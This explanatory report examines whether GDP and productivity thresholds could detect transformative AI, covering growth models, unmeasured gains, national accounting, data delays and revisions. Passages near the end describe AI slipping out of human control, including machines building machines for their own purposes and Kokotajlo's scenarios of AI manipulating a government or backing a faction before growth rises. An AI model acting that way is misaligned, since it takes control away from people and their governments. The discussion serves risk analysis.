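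### Every good explodes and GDP does not

A second model goes further, with an endless line of goods that each become free in unlimited quantities, good 1 at time 1, good 2 at time 2 and so on, with others in between. Until a good becomes free, its price falls at an accelerating rate. People again gain only a limited benefit from each good, so they spend nothing on goods that are already free or still too expensive, and all their money goes to goods that will become free within the next unit of time.

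The table shows the quantity and weight of one good as its moment approaches. When the time left is i, the quantity is −ln(i) and the weight is −4i ln(i).

| Time left | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth rate of quantity | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 400% |

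As the good's growth rate approaches infinity, its weight approaches zero, and their product stays constant. Adding these products across all goods gives GDP growth of 400% per unit of time, forever. The unit can be any length. If it is a century, the economy grows by a steady 4% a year while one good after another becomes free.

Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, so output of that book has in effect exploded already. Readers responded by spending their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that something similar explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) reaches a related result with a model in which inventors add a constant number of new goods each period. Measured GDP can grow steadily in this model even though none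 of the quantity, quality or variety of goods grows exponentially. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point but leaves open how much of the past century's growth it explains.

Trammell's model partly supports the use of GDP. Total utility in the model is t + ½, so people gain the same amount in every period, and steady growth describes their lives fairly well. If AI cut the time between one good's moment and the next to a tenth, GDP growth would also be ten times higher. The model shows that output of existing goods can explode without raising GDP growth. For GDP to miss a real acceleration, AI would also have to change the kind of goods people buy, as the quartets did.

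### Self-copying robots

Trammell himself thinks explosive GDP growth is a natural central case if machines can do everything people do. Suppose each robot can build A more in a year, and people devote a fraction s of the robots' work to building robots. The number of robots then grows at a rate of s × A per year. If each robot can build two a year and half of them work on building more, the number doubles in a year. Better technology raises A, so growth speeds up.

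Biology suggests that A could become very large. Trammell notes that octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, at least while food and space last, even though each egg has to build an entire octopus by itself. Robots could share the work through specialised supply chains. Growth at that rate would be six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's, and the choice between thresholds of 20%, 30% and 100% would not matter.

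He also argues, more simply, that if robots could do everything we would have done, but a hundred times faster, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. Both arguments have gaps. Growth in the number of robots equals growth in GDP only if spending doesn't shift towards goods whose output grows at a different rate, and some inventions may have to come one after another, however many robots work on them.

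His forecast for peak growth is therefore very wide. He gives a chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or aspects of government, permanently limits GDP growth before it rises more than tenfold. Otherwise, he gives a one-in-four chance that new goods, regulation or slow adoption keep peak growth to no more than ten times today's rate. The total chance of a peak that low is therefore about 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2.

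Cotra and Davidson set their threshold at ten times today's growth. So a researcher who expects machines to automate everything, and who takes seriously the possibility of growth a million times faster than today's, still thinks the odds are about even that growth will ever exceed that threshold. His definition of a peak is fairly strict, however, because the rate has to last until output has grown tenfold, which takes almost nine years at 30% a year. Davidson's test requires only one year of such growth, so it should be somewhat more likely to be met.

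Some of these limits also mean that a government could meet a growth threshold by making people worse off. For example, if spending on rented beaches, historical artefacts and string quartets were holding GDP growth down, banning that spending would take it out of the average, and growth would jump.

Trammell doubts that any single number can replace GDP. He would track energy use to measure how fast people consume the universe's resources, and he allows that GDP growth may be a tolerable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing. For living standards, he and the economist Charles Jones propose using the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much money people will accept or give up for small changes in their risk of death. People who have more to live for should pay more to stay alive, so the figure should reflect new goods that a price index misses. In their formula,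 growth in lifetime utility equals growth in the value of a statistical life, plus the rate at which people discount the future, minus the interest rate.

For the United States, this gives a more than fivefold rise in lifetime utility since 1940, compared with about a doubling by conventional methods. But Trammell and Jones also report that if the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. In one version of their estimates, it has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980, a period that includes the arrival of the internet. A one-point error in the interest rate changes measured growth by one point, so a trigger based on this index could depend more on the choice of interest rate than on AI's effects.

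## What do output measures leave out?

GDP gives weight only to things that have a price, so it leaves out an answer from a free chatbot, an extra year of life or the loss of the right to vote. AI could change all of these a great deal, so a growth threshold could fail to detect transformative AI even if economists agreed on how to weight everything people buy.

### Gains that nobody pays for

National accountants value a company's output at its price, which for a web search is zero. Advertisers pay for the search engine and recover the cost through the prices of their own products, so some of the money enters GDP indirectly. *Chapter 22*, the United Nations' draft chapter on digitalisation for the latest international accounting standard, argues that this leaves the suppliers' total output correctly measured. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) objects that advertisers pay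 for the number of viewers, regardless of how much those viewers benefit. The two positions are compatible because advertising revenue can measure what a company sells but poorly reflect what its users gain.

A free product can even lower GDP by replacing one that people paid for. A shopper who used to buy a $300 phone and a $200 camera might now buy only a $300 phone with a camera in it. She can still do everything she did before, but she spends $200 less. Real GDP falls too, unless statisticians treat the new phone as a better product and record a price cut. American statisticians began making this adjustment for phones only in 2018. Between 2010 and 2017, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the number of photos people took each year rose from 350 billion to about 2.5 trillion, while sales of digital cameras collapsed. Free legal advice from an AI system would have the same effect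 on GDP if it replaced a $300 consultation.

Output measures also leave out unpaid work at home, such as baking bread for the family. If household robots took over the cooking and cleaning that people now pay others to do, these measures would include the sale of the robots but not their daily work.

A test based on world output would miss a transformation whose gains people took as free time, but a productivity threshold could detect it. If AI let everyone produce 30% more per hour, and everyone worked fewer hours for the same income, a 2,000-hour working year would shrink to about 1,540 hours. GDP would not change, but total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by about 19%, if labour accounts for two-thirds of inputs and capital stays the same.

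Longer life affects GDP mainly through spending on health care and the extra work that healthy people do. A cheap pill that prevented most cancers might reduce health spending. The national accounts also undervalue knowledge that people give away. Under the draft UN rules, statisticians value free software from a university or government at what it cost to make, even if companies would pay far more for a similar product. Volunteers' unpaid work on an online encyclopedia or open-source software doesn't count at all.

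### How statisticians record AI inside a company

When companies pay for AI, the money enters the accounts, but the benefit is hard to trace. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) explains the American practice with three simplified examples.

| Transaction | How statisticians record it | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A telecoms company buys customer-service software with AI in it for $100 | Investment in software | $100 |
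| The company develops the AI and the software itself | $50 of research investment and $50 of software investment | $100 |
| A software firm pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months, then sells a custom program for $100 | The $25 is an intermediate input and the $100 is the buyer's investment | $100 |

An intermediate input is something a business uses up in making its product, like the miller's flour in a loaf of bread. In the third example, the AI provider contributes $25 of the final $100 and the software firm contributes $75. The $25 probably understates what AI added to the economy, because it leaves out any productivity the firm gained by using the code generator. That gain is part of the firm's profit, where statisticians can't separate it from the effects of good management or a rich client.

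GDP therefore includes the gain but doesn't attribute it to AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, confirms that no line in the American accounts identifies AI's economic impact. Its main statistical model indicates that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. A pure growth threshold can be applied without identifying AI's contribution, but the accounts lack the information needed for a definition that requires AI to have *caused* the growth.

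In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP. The previous version, from 2008, did not mention AI. The new one classes AI as a special type of software and encourages countries to report investment in it separately.

It also treats data as an asset. If a company collects and organises data that it will use for more than a year, the cost now counts as investment and adds to GDP. The United Nations expects only a handful of the new recommendations to affect GDP, and names data as one of two that may have a larger effect. It found that the effect on the level of GDP was "not trivial" in trial estimates for Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States.

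Even with a separate line for AI in the national accounts, much AI will be recorded elsewhere. A company that rents an AI system by the month buys a service, so it owns no AI asset. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the guidance note behind the change, gives the example of a farmer's self-driving tractor, which statisticians record as equipment. Statisticians also don't record investment when an AI system improves by learning on the job, because that learning is likely to cost little. The guidance note recommends treating better performance as a fall in the price of a subscription, which requires measuring how much the system has improved.

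### Harms that raise output, and harms that leave no trace

The economist Daron Acemoglu uses the term "bad tasks" for tasks that earn money but make people worse off, such as manipulating consumers more effectively. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates AI's overall effect from the share of tasks it changes and the average saving on each. According to Highfill and colleagues, this method implies that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

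Acemoglu's figures for bad tasks are separate from that total. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, reports his estimate that these tasks might raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. Each dollar of such output would then leave people 36 cents worse off. The estimate relies on research into social media, which people may join because their friends have, even though they would all prefer that it did not exist.

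The reply objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh useful ones. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Tyler Cowen similarly doubts that people generate pictures or songs with AI because they feel trapped, and thinks most of them simply enjoy it. These are good objections to the number, but the accounting point holds if even one scam-writing business succeeds, because its sales add to output and its victims' distress is not subtracted.

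Insecurity can also rise with output. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling observes that some of the gloomiest forecasts for jobs assume unprecedented growth. He quotes Dario Amodei's prediction of an economy that grows 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. That would be a disaster for many families and a radical change in most people's working lives, yet growth would be only a third of Davidson's 30%.

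National accounts contain little information about who holds power. Statisticians value most government services at cost, so a surveillance system that costs $1 billion adds about $1 billion to GDP, whether it catches a few burglars or makes opposition to the government impossible. The accounts also have no entry for loss of human control over AI. If machines ran the factories and built more machines for their own purposes, statisticians following today's rules could record the new machines as a surge in investment.

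### Three ways to repair GDP

GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, adds an estimate of what new and free goods are worth to the people who use them. To value Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 2,885 American users in 2016 and 2017. Each user chose whether to keep Facebook or give it up for a month for a payment, set at random at one of twelve amounts between $1 and $1,000. The researchers carried out one choice in 200 and checked online that the people they paid stayed off Facebook.

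The median user wanted $42.17 to give up Facebook for a month, or $506 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about $33 to $54 for the monthly figure. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so the researchers also needed a price at which nobody would have used it, which they estimated at $2,152 a year. They calculated that Facebook had raised American welfare by $231 billion between 2003 and 2017. Counting this gain adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to annual growth, depending on the method. Counting improvements in smartphones adds about 0.63 points, based on a smaller laboratory study of phone cameras in the Netherlands.

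The Facebook result is sensitive to extreme answers. More than a fifth of users refused to give up Facebook for a month even for $1,000. The researchers left out the $1 and $1,000 offers when estimating the price at which nobody would use Facebook. Including them raises that price to $8,126 and the welfare gain to just over $1 trillion.

GDP-B can also count Acemoglu's "bad tasks" as benefits. A user who stays on Facebook only because her friends are there will still demand money to quit without them. GDP-B counts that amount as a benefit, even if she and all her friends would be happier without the service. To detect this, researchers would have to ask how much she would pay for everyone to leave together.

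Expanded GDP, a measure from the economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura, includes home production. It counts what people make by combining bought ingredients with their own time, as well as the ingredients themselves. The United States already publishes an account of unpaid housework but doesn't include it in GDP.

The welfare measure of Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, which Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong adapted for English workers, covers more. It is based on a person who will live a random life in one of two societies. Jones and Klenow calculate how much her consumption would have to change for both to be equally attractive. In a simple version, expected lifetime utility is

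U = e × [ū + ln(c) + v(l) − σ²/2]

Here e is life expectancy, c is consumption, v(l) is the value of leisure, σ measures inequality in consumption, and ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive. Suppose a year of life is worth 5 on a scale where doubling consumption adds 0.69. Then raising life expectancy from 80 to 88 years is as good as a 65% rise in consumption, because 5 × 88/80 = 5.5 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

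| Omission | GDP-B | Expanded GDP | Jones–Klenow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free digital services | Yes, if surveyed | Only through home production | No |
| Home production | No | Yes | No |
| Leisure | No | No | Yes |
| Longer life | No | No | Yes |
| Knowledge given away | Only what consumers use directly | No | No |
| Bad tasks | No, and may count them as gains | No | Only through effects on life, leisure or inequality |
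| Insecurity | No | No | Partly, through inequality |
| Concentrated power, loss of control | No | No | No |

In principle, surveys could fill more of the gaps. Trammell suggests that researchers could put a price on better weather, health or even freedom by asking how much money people would accept to go without them. Such a survey would be hard to run honestly in a country where people had just lost their freedom. The deeper problem Trammell sees in GDP would also remain, because people differ in what they want and divide their spending differently as they get richer.

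### Could the gaps hide a transformation?

Economists have already argued, on a smaller scale, about whether GDP misses the gains from new technology. Growth in American labour productivity fell from about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004 to about 1.3% a year in the following decade, just as smartphones and social media spread. Pessimists such as Robert Gordon thought innovation had weakened. Others suspected that the gains were real but didn't show up in GDP because they were free.

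Unmeasured gains mostly did not explain the productivity slowdown. To explain it, they would have to have grown, because a gap of constant size lowers measured growth equally before and during the slowdown. Earlier statistics had also missed a great deal, including much of the improvement in computers and the early benefits of email and the web. The economist Chad Syverson also pointed out that productivity slowed in many rich countries, whether or not they used digital technology heavily. Facebook's 0.11 points are small compared with a slowdown of 1.5 points. The 0.63 points for smartphones are substantial, but they would help explain the slowdown only if the previous decade had no omissions of similar size.

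Unmeasured gains would have to be far larger to hide a transformation. In the table, measured output starts at 100 with no unmeasured gains, then grows by 3% a year while the true total, including unmeasured gains, grows by 30%.

| After | Measured output | True total | Unmeasured gains needed | Unmeasured gains relative to measured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 103 | 130 | 27 | 0.3 times |
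| 5 years | 116 | 371 | 255 | 2.2 times |
| 10 years | 134 | 1,379 | 1,244 | 9.3 times |

In the United States, where GDP was $19.4 trillion in 2017, the first year would require $5.2 trillion in new unmeasured gains. At the median valuation, Facebook was worth $102 billion a year to its 202 million American users. The country would need about 51 new services as valuable as Facebook in the first year and about 68 more in the second. If one free service with as many users provided the whole first-year gain, each user would have to value it at about $26,000 a year. The required gain is even larger if unmeasured gains are already large at the start, because the 30% growth then applies to a larger total.

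Familiar free apps could not plausibly hide growth of 30%, but they could matter for a lower threshold. If TFP normally grows by 1% a year, reaching three times the historical average requires two extra points. Facebook and smartphones together add about 0.7 points to welfare growth, ignoring any overlap between them. A few more products like these might determine whether a country met the threshold.

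Of the things output measures leave out, longer life is the most likely to be large enough to make up the difference between 3% and 30% growth. With the same formula and assumed value of 5 for a year of life, 3% growth in consumption would be as good as 30% growth if life expectancy also rose from 80 to about 84 in one year. Over ten years, life expectancy would have to reach about 115. That would be an extraordinary medical achievement, but it fits what people mean by transformative AI, and GDP growth could stay near 3% throughout. The result depends heavily on the assumed value of a year of life. With a value of 2 instead of 5, life expectancy would have to reach about 161 over the same ten years.

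### A transformation for the worse

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes catastrophes. If an AI system helped someone release a virus that killed a billion people, or started a war between nuclear powers, few would deny that AI had changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But world output would fall, perhaps by half, so no growth threshold would be met.

A growth threshold might be met for the wrong reason, such as recovery from a disaster. If output fell from 100 to 50 and recovered to 66 the next year, growth in the recovery year would be 32%. That would meet Davidson's test for explosive growth, even though the world would still be about a third poorer than before the disaster. Christiano's four-year doubling could also occur if the recovery continued to 100.

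Using output per head could make matters worse. If a plague killed half the population but left the farms and factories standing, total output might fall by 40%. Output per head would then rise by 20%, which would look like exceptional economic growth.

The obvious remedy is to set a threshold for falls in output as well as rises. A fall of 23% would correspond to growth of 30%, since output that falls by 23% must grow by 30% to recover. Applied to world output, this threshold should give few false alarms, because even in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed much of the economy, world output fell by only about 3%. But an asteroid or a war without AI could also meet the threshold, so someone would still have to decide whether AI caused the fall.

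A two-way threshold would also miss a permanent dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone and kept the economy growing at 3% a year. If AI killed everybody, as Yudkowsky expects, nobody would be left to record the fall in output.

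## How late would the signal arrive?

Even if AI does raise output, nobody can see the rise in official statistics straight away. Four delays come between an invention and a reliable figure:

- from the invention of an AI system to its wide use;
- from wide use to higher output;
- from higher output to the first published estimate;
- from the first estimate to a settled one.

Companies and workers determine how quickly AI raises output. Statistical offices determine how long everyone then waits to find out.

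### From invention to use

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth didn't pick up until about 1995. Such delays occur partly because companies often have a technology for years before they reorganise around it. According to the American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 89% of US businesses with at least 100 employees were using the internet for basics such as email by the end of 2000, but only 13% had moved on to uses such as online sales.

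AI spread slowly at first. In 2021, 4.8% of US businesses used it, though the share was 44.2% among those with at least 25,000 employees. Adoption has since sped up, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), still found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, with only a small effect on the country's productivity growth. The economist Daniel Rock, quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, thinks the AI effect in today's productivity figures probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to appear in them. If he is right, this delay and the next one together last roughly a decade.

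### From use to output

When companies reorganise, measured productivity can fall before it rises. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output drops to $9 million. Hours worked haven't changed, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten employees may have created a new way of working worth more than the lost $1 million, but statisticians don't count it as output. Once the redesign is finished, all 100 return to production and make $12 million of goods a year. Measured productivity then rises by 33%, although it is only 20% above where it began.

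*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) named this pattern after the shape it makes on a chart. Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are building up these unmeasured assets, and overstate it later, when the assets help produce goods but statisticians don't count them as an input. The 2018 version of the paper adjusted US figures for investment of this kind linked to computers, and estimated that total factor productivity (TFP) was 11.3% higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The effect of AI was still small but growing.

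These estimates imply that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. An error of that size couldn't prevent the figures from showing growth of 30%, but if the historical average is about 1%, it could delay when measured growth reaches three times that average.

The error could be much larger in a fast transition, because firms would have more to reorganise at once. Suppose true output grows by 30% in a year and firms put a tenth of it into uncounted reorganisation, up from nothing the year before. Measured growth is 1.30 × 0.90 − 1, or 17%. If true output grows by another 30% the next year and the reorganisation stops, measured growth is 1.30 / 0.90 − 1, or 44%. Measured growth would reach a 30% threshold a year late, and would then overstate true growth by 14 percentage points.

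There is already some evidence of a J-curve for AI. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a set of US Census Bureau slides by Jarmin, cites research that found one in American manufacturing. Brynjolfsson thinks the US economy as a whole is now moving up the curve. In February 2026 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that the data for 2025 suggested a shift from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", though he cautioned, according to Fortune (2026), that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

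### From output to the first estimate

The United States publishes an "advance" estimate of GDP about one month after a quarter ends, a second estimate after two months and a third after three, according to *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024). World totals take longer because the IMF and the World Bank have to wait for figures from national offices.

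| Figure | First estimate | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 25 November and 23 December 2026, then annual updates |
| US GDP, whole of 2026 | 28 January 2027 | 25 February and 31 March 2027, then annual updates |
| US TFP by major industry, 2025 | 20 November 2026 | Later releases |
| World output, IMF | January after the year ends, partly a forecast | April, July and October |
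| World output, World Bank | January, partly a forecast | June, with national figures around July |
| Purchasing-power rates for 2021 | May 2024 | Next international price survey |

The IMF's January figure comes out before most countries have published any data for the last quarter of the year, so April is the earliest sensible date for judging whether the world has met a threshold. A productivity threshold might take longer to judge, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 came out almost eleven months after the year ended.

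Release dates can also slip. After a government shutdown, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Economic Release Schedule Update* moved the second estimate of GDP for 2025 from 26 February to 13 March 2026. A two-week delay hardly matters to an economist, but a law with a deadline would need a rule for what happens if the figure hasn't been published by then.

### From the first estimate to a settled one

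First estimates of GDP growth often change a good deal. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised growth at 4.3%, up from the October estimate of 3.4% four weeks earlier. A trigger set at 4% would therefore not have been met until November. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 rose from 1.6% in May to 2.1% in June and 2.5% in September.

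Changes of this size are normal. Fixler and colleagues found that between 1999 and 2022, the advance estimate of annualised real quarterly growth differed from the latest available figure by an average of 1.21 percentage points. The third estimate was barely closer, with an average difference of 1.19 points. Upward and downward revisions almost cancelled out, so the early figures were noisy but not biased. For growth before adjusting for prices, the advance estimate matched the latest figure 97% of the time on whether the economy was growing or shrinking.

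A revision of one or two percentage points wouldn't matter if growth went from 3% to 50%. But early estimates might be less reliable in a sudden acceleration than in ordinary times, because statisticians fill gaps in the early data by projecting past trends. Suppose the whole economy is growing by 30%, but statisticians have good data for only 80% of it and assume the usual 3% for the rest. Their first estimate would be 24.6%.

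GDP figures stay open to revision for years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reports that it typically revises the past five years of GDP each September, and its 2026 update went back to the first quarter of 2021. About every five years it also makes a comprehensive revision, which can change definitions and reach further back. The 2026 update changed the price index for consumer software to better reflect what consumers now buy. Statisticians may therefore change how they measure software prices in the middle of an AI boom, which would also change growth figures from several years earlier.

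World totals also depend on purchasing-power rates, which come from international price surveys held every few years. In December 2007, the results of the 2005 survey cut the estimated size of China's economy by about 40%, although its actual output had not changed. China was growing much faster than the rest of the world, so its smaller weight led the IMF to lower its estimate of world growth in 2007 by about half a percentage point.

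The largest revisions come from rebasing, which means recomputing a GDP series with a newer base year, new sources or new weights. In April 2014, Nigeria's statistical office replaced its 1990 base year with 2010. Its estimate of GDP for 2013 rose by about 89%, from roughly $270 billion to $510 billion, and Nigeria overtook South Africa as the largest economy in Africa. The old series had largely left out mobile phones and the film industry, which had developed since 1990.

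Nigerian statisticians recalculated earlier years too, so the rebasing did not produce a burst of growth. It actually lowered measured growth for 2012 from over 6% to about 4%. But anyone who compared the new figure for 2013 with the old one for 2012 would have found that the economy had almost doubled in a year. A growth rule therefore has to require that both figures come from the same vintage, meaning the same published version of the data. (Argentina's rebasing that year ended in court, because payments on some of its bonds depended on growth.)

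Even when the figures are good, economists may take years to agree on what they show. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) dates the last American productivity boom to 1995–2004. Most forecasters did not raise their long-run projections until about 1999, partly because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. In October 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis also began to count software as investment, which raised measured growth. That year the economist Robert Gordon still argued that the acceleration was confined almost entirely to the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. Most forecasters thus took about four years to recognise an acceleration of 1 to 1.5 percentage points. A jump to 30% would be far easier to see, but the world would also change far more during each year of delay.

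### Three years of 30% growth

Suppose world economic growth jumps from 3% to 30% a year on 1 January and stays there. Suppose also that a law takes effect only after three years of such growth, so that a rebound from a war or a pandemic can't trigger it by itself.

| Years since the jump | Event | World output (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The first year of fast growth ends | 1.30 |
| 1.3 | The IMF publishes its April estimate for that year | 1.41 |
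| 3.0 | The third year ends | 2.20 |
| 3.3 | The April estimate confirms the third year | 2.38 |
| 3.8 | The IMF revises that estimate in October | 2.71 |
| 7.75 | US statisticians make their last regular annual update to the third year | 7.64 |

The law takes effect about 3.3 years after the jump, when output is already about 2.4 times its old level. Most of the wait comes from the three-year requirement, and the statisticians add only four months. If the legislature insisted on figures no longer open to regular revision, it would have to wait until output was more than seven times its old level. Asterisk's version of the threshold, which requires a decade of fast growth, could not be confirmed until output was about fifteen times its old level.

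This timeline is slightly too optimistic, because annual growth figures normally compare one year's average output with the previous year's. In the first year after the jump, output starts at its old level and climbs, so its average is only about 16% above the previous year's. By this measure, growth doesn't reach 30% until the second year. The IMF would confirm three years of 30% growth 4.3 years after the jump, when output would have roughly tripled.

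A rule based on quarterly growth would be faster but much easier to set off by accident. US real GDP grew at an annualised rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic closures.

### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Two economists have already tied a productivity threshold to official data and fixed dates. Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that US private nonfarm business labour productivity, or output per hour worked, would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400 (Marketplace, 2025). Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed it to rise by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson expected AI to produce that increase after an initial dip.

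Brynjolfsson is ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in August, put average growth at 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. If later revisions leave these figures roughly unchanged, Brynjolfsson needs growth of only about 1.1% a year until the end of 2029. Even if growth returned to the rate that Gordon gave for the 2010s, the result would still be very close. On Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, 14 forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance in August 2026, which is lower than this arithmetic suggests.

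Estimates of productivity growth in 2025 have fallen during the bet. In February, Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by roughly 2.7% that year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the figure at 2.2% in March and had revised it to 2.1% by August. Its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 fell from 2.8% to 1.6% over the same months. Revisions like these won't matter if Brynjolfsson wins by a wide margin. But if the average is 1.85% in early 2030, the winner could depend on which version of the data the two men use, and the sentence that states their bet doesn't specify one.

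The starting date is also awkward. Productivity rose sharply during the pandemic and then fell back, and Syverson thinks most of this swing was spurious. For example, when low-paid service workers lost their jobs, average output per hour went up although nobody had become more productive. The rise and fall should roughly cancel out over ten years, but they might have decided a two-year bet that began in 2020.

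Even a clear win for Brynjolfsson would not show that AI was responsible, because the terms do not require it to be. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Although the cause is still disputed, the Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI for the first time in the projections it gave Congress in February 2026, according to CSIS.

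### Faster signals

Researchers can get some information much sooner than GDP figures. Payroll companies such as ADP process pay for large numbers of workers, and job sites record vacancies as employers post them. AI companies know how much people use their systems and, for some tasks, how much time those systems save. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although AI's effect on national figures is still unclear.

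Looking at a single industry can also help, as it would have in eighteenth-century Britain. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the whole economy.

Fast data have their own weaknesses. Payroll and vacancy data cover large and highly digital businesses best. Companies that cut jobs after adopting AI may be less willing to share their records, which would make job losses look rarer than they are. Data on AI usage can rise for years without any change in output. They also belong to the AI companies, which might prefer a low reading if a high one brought new legal duties.

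Brookings, an American think tank, has published a proposal to combine usage data from AI companies with government surveys in a "Generative AI Intensity Index". This would make the data harder for any one company to distort, but the index would still measure adoption rather than its effect on output.

A nowcast estimates current GDP growth from the monthly data available so far. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta updates one several times a month. Its model relies on past relationships between those data and GDP, and AI could change those relationships. Falling employment has usually meant falling output. If firms replaced workers with AI and produced more, a nowcast that gave weight to employment could indicate a recession during a boom. Nowcasts would probably be least reliable during the kind of transition a threshold is supposed to detect.

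In a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group of economists asked governments for "granular and timely" data on AI and jobs. The Cambridge economists Coyle and Poquiz expect an AI transformation to be hard to see in current statistics and want new measures based on the tasks people do.

The American Economic Association's committee on economic statistics had looked at the problem in more detail. In January 2025 it brought together 40 economists, statisticians and other experts, and in February it published a summary of their discussion, which it did not present as an agreed position. Their main requests were:

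- steady funding for the Census Bureau's large business surveys, the only representative source on how American firms use AI;
- questions about how firms use AI, because soon almost every firm will answer yes when asked whether it does;
- easier access to company records, through standard data-sharing terms or a secure research centre;
- industry and occupation codes that identify AI work.

The participants recognised that fast data and thorough data are hard to combine. The Census Bureau's short fortnightly survey produces results in about a month, while its annual survey takes a year or more but covers much else besides AI. The American Economic Association summary concludes that the fuller data are "worth the wait" for measuring broad economic effects. That is a sensible priority for research, but a legislature that wanted to act early would need to put speed ahead of thoroughness.

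Industry and occupation codes change even more slowly. In 2025, American industry codes had one category for AI, and occupation codes had none. The next set of occupation codes is due in 2028 and should last until 2037, so a job that AI creates in 2029 may have no code of its own for almost a decade.

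## Can AI transform the world before output accelerates, and can output jump without it?

A growth threshold might mislead even if statisticians could measure output perfectly and publish it the same day. AI might change the world decisively while growth stayed at 3%. Growth might also pass 30% in a country where AI had done very little.

### The point of no return

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes the best-known case that AI could determine the world's future before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies dangers from advanced AI, argues that people who hope to reduce the risks of AI need to know how long they have left to act. The date they care about is therefore the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to change the outcome. This could be a long period in which people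 gradually lose influence.

His argument then runs as follows:

1. Faster world growth would be an effect of new AI abilities. He doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, could speed up world growth within about twenty years.
2. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of new AI abilities, but perhaps of different ones.
3. Each effect takes time to follow from the abilities behind it, and the two delays may differ.
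4. The two dates will therefore be close together only if the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar. Anyone who expects this has to argue for it.

Suppose AI that can run factories cheaply exists in 2029 and takes five years to raise world growth, while AI that can manipulate a government exists in 2030 and takes one year to succeed. The point of no return would then come in 2031 and faster growth in 2034, even though the economically useful ability came first.

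These steps show that the dates could be far apart, but they don't show which would come first. For that, Kokotajlo lists nine kinds of scenario in which the point of no return precedes faster growth, by which he means growth of at least about 9% a year. They include these:

- A single AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. To replace people in ordinary jobs, AI has to be cheaper than they are.
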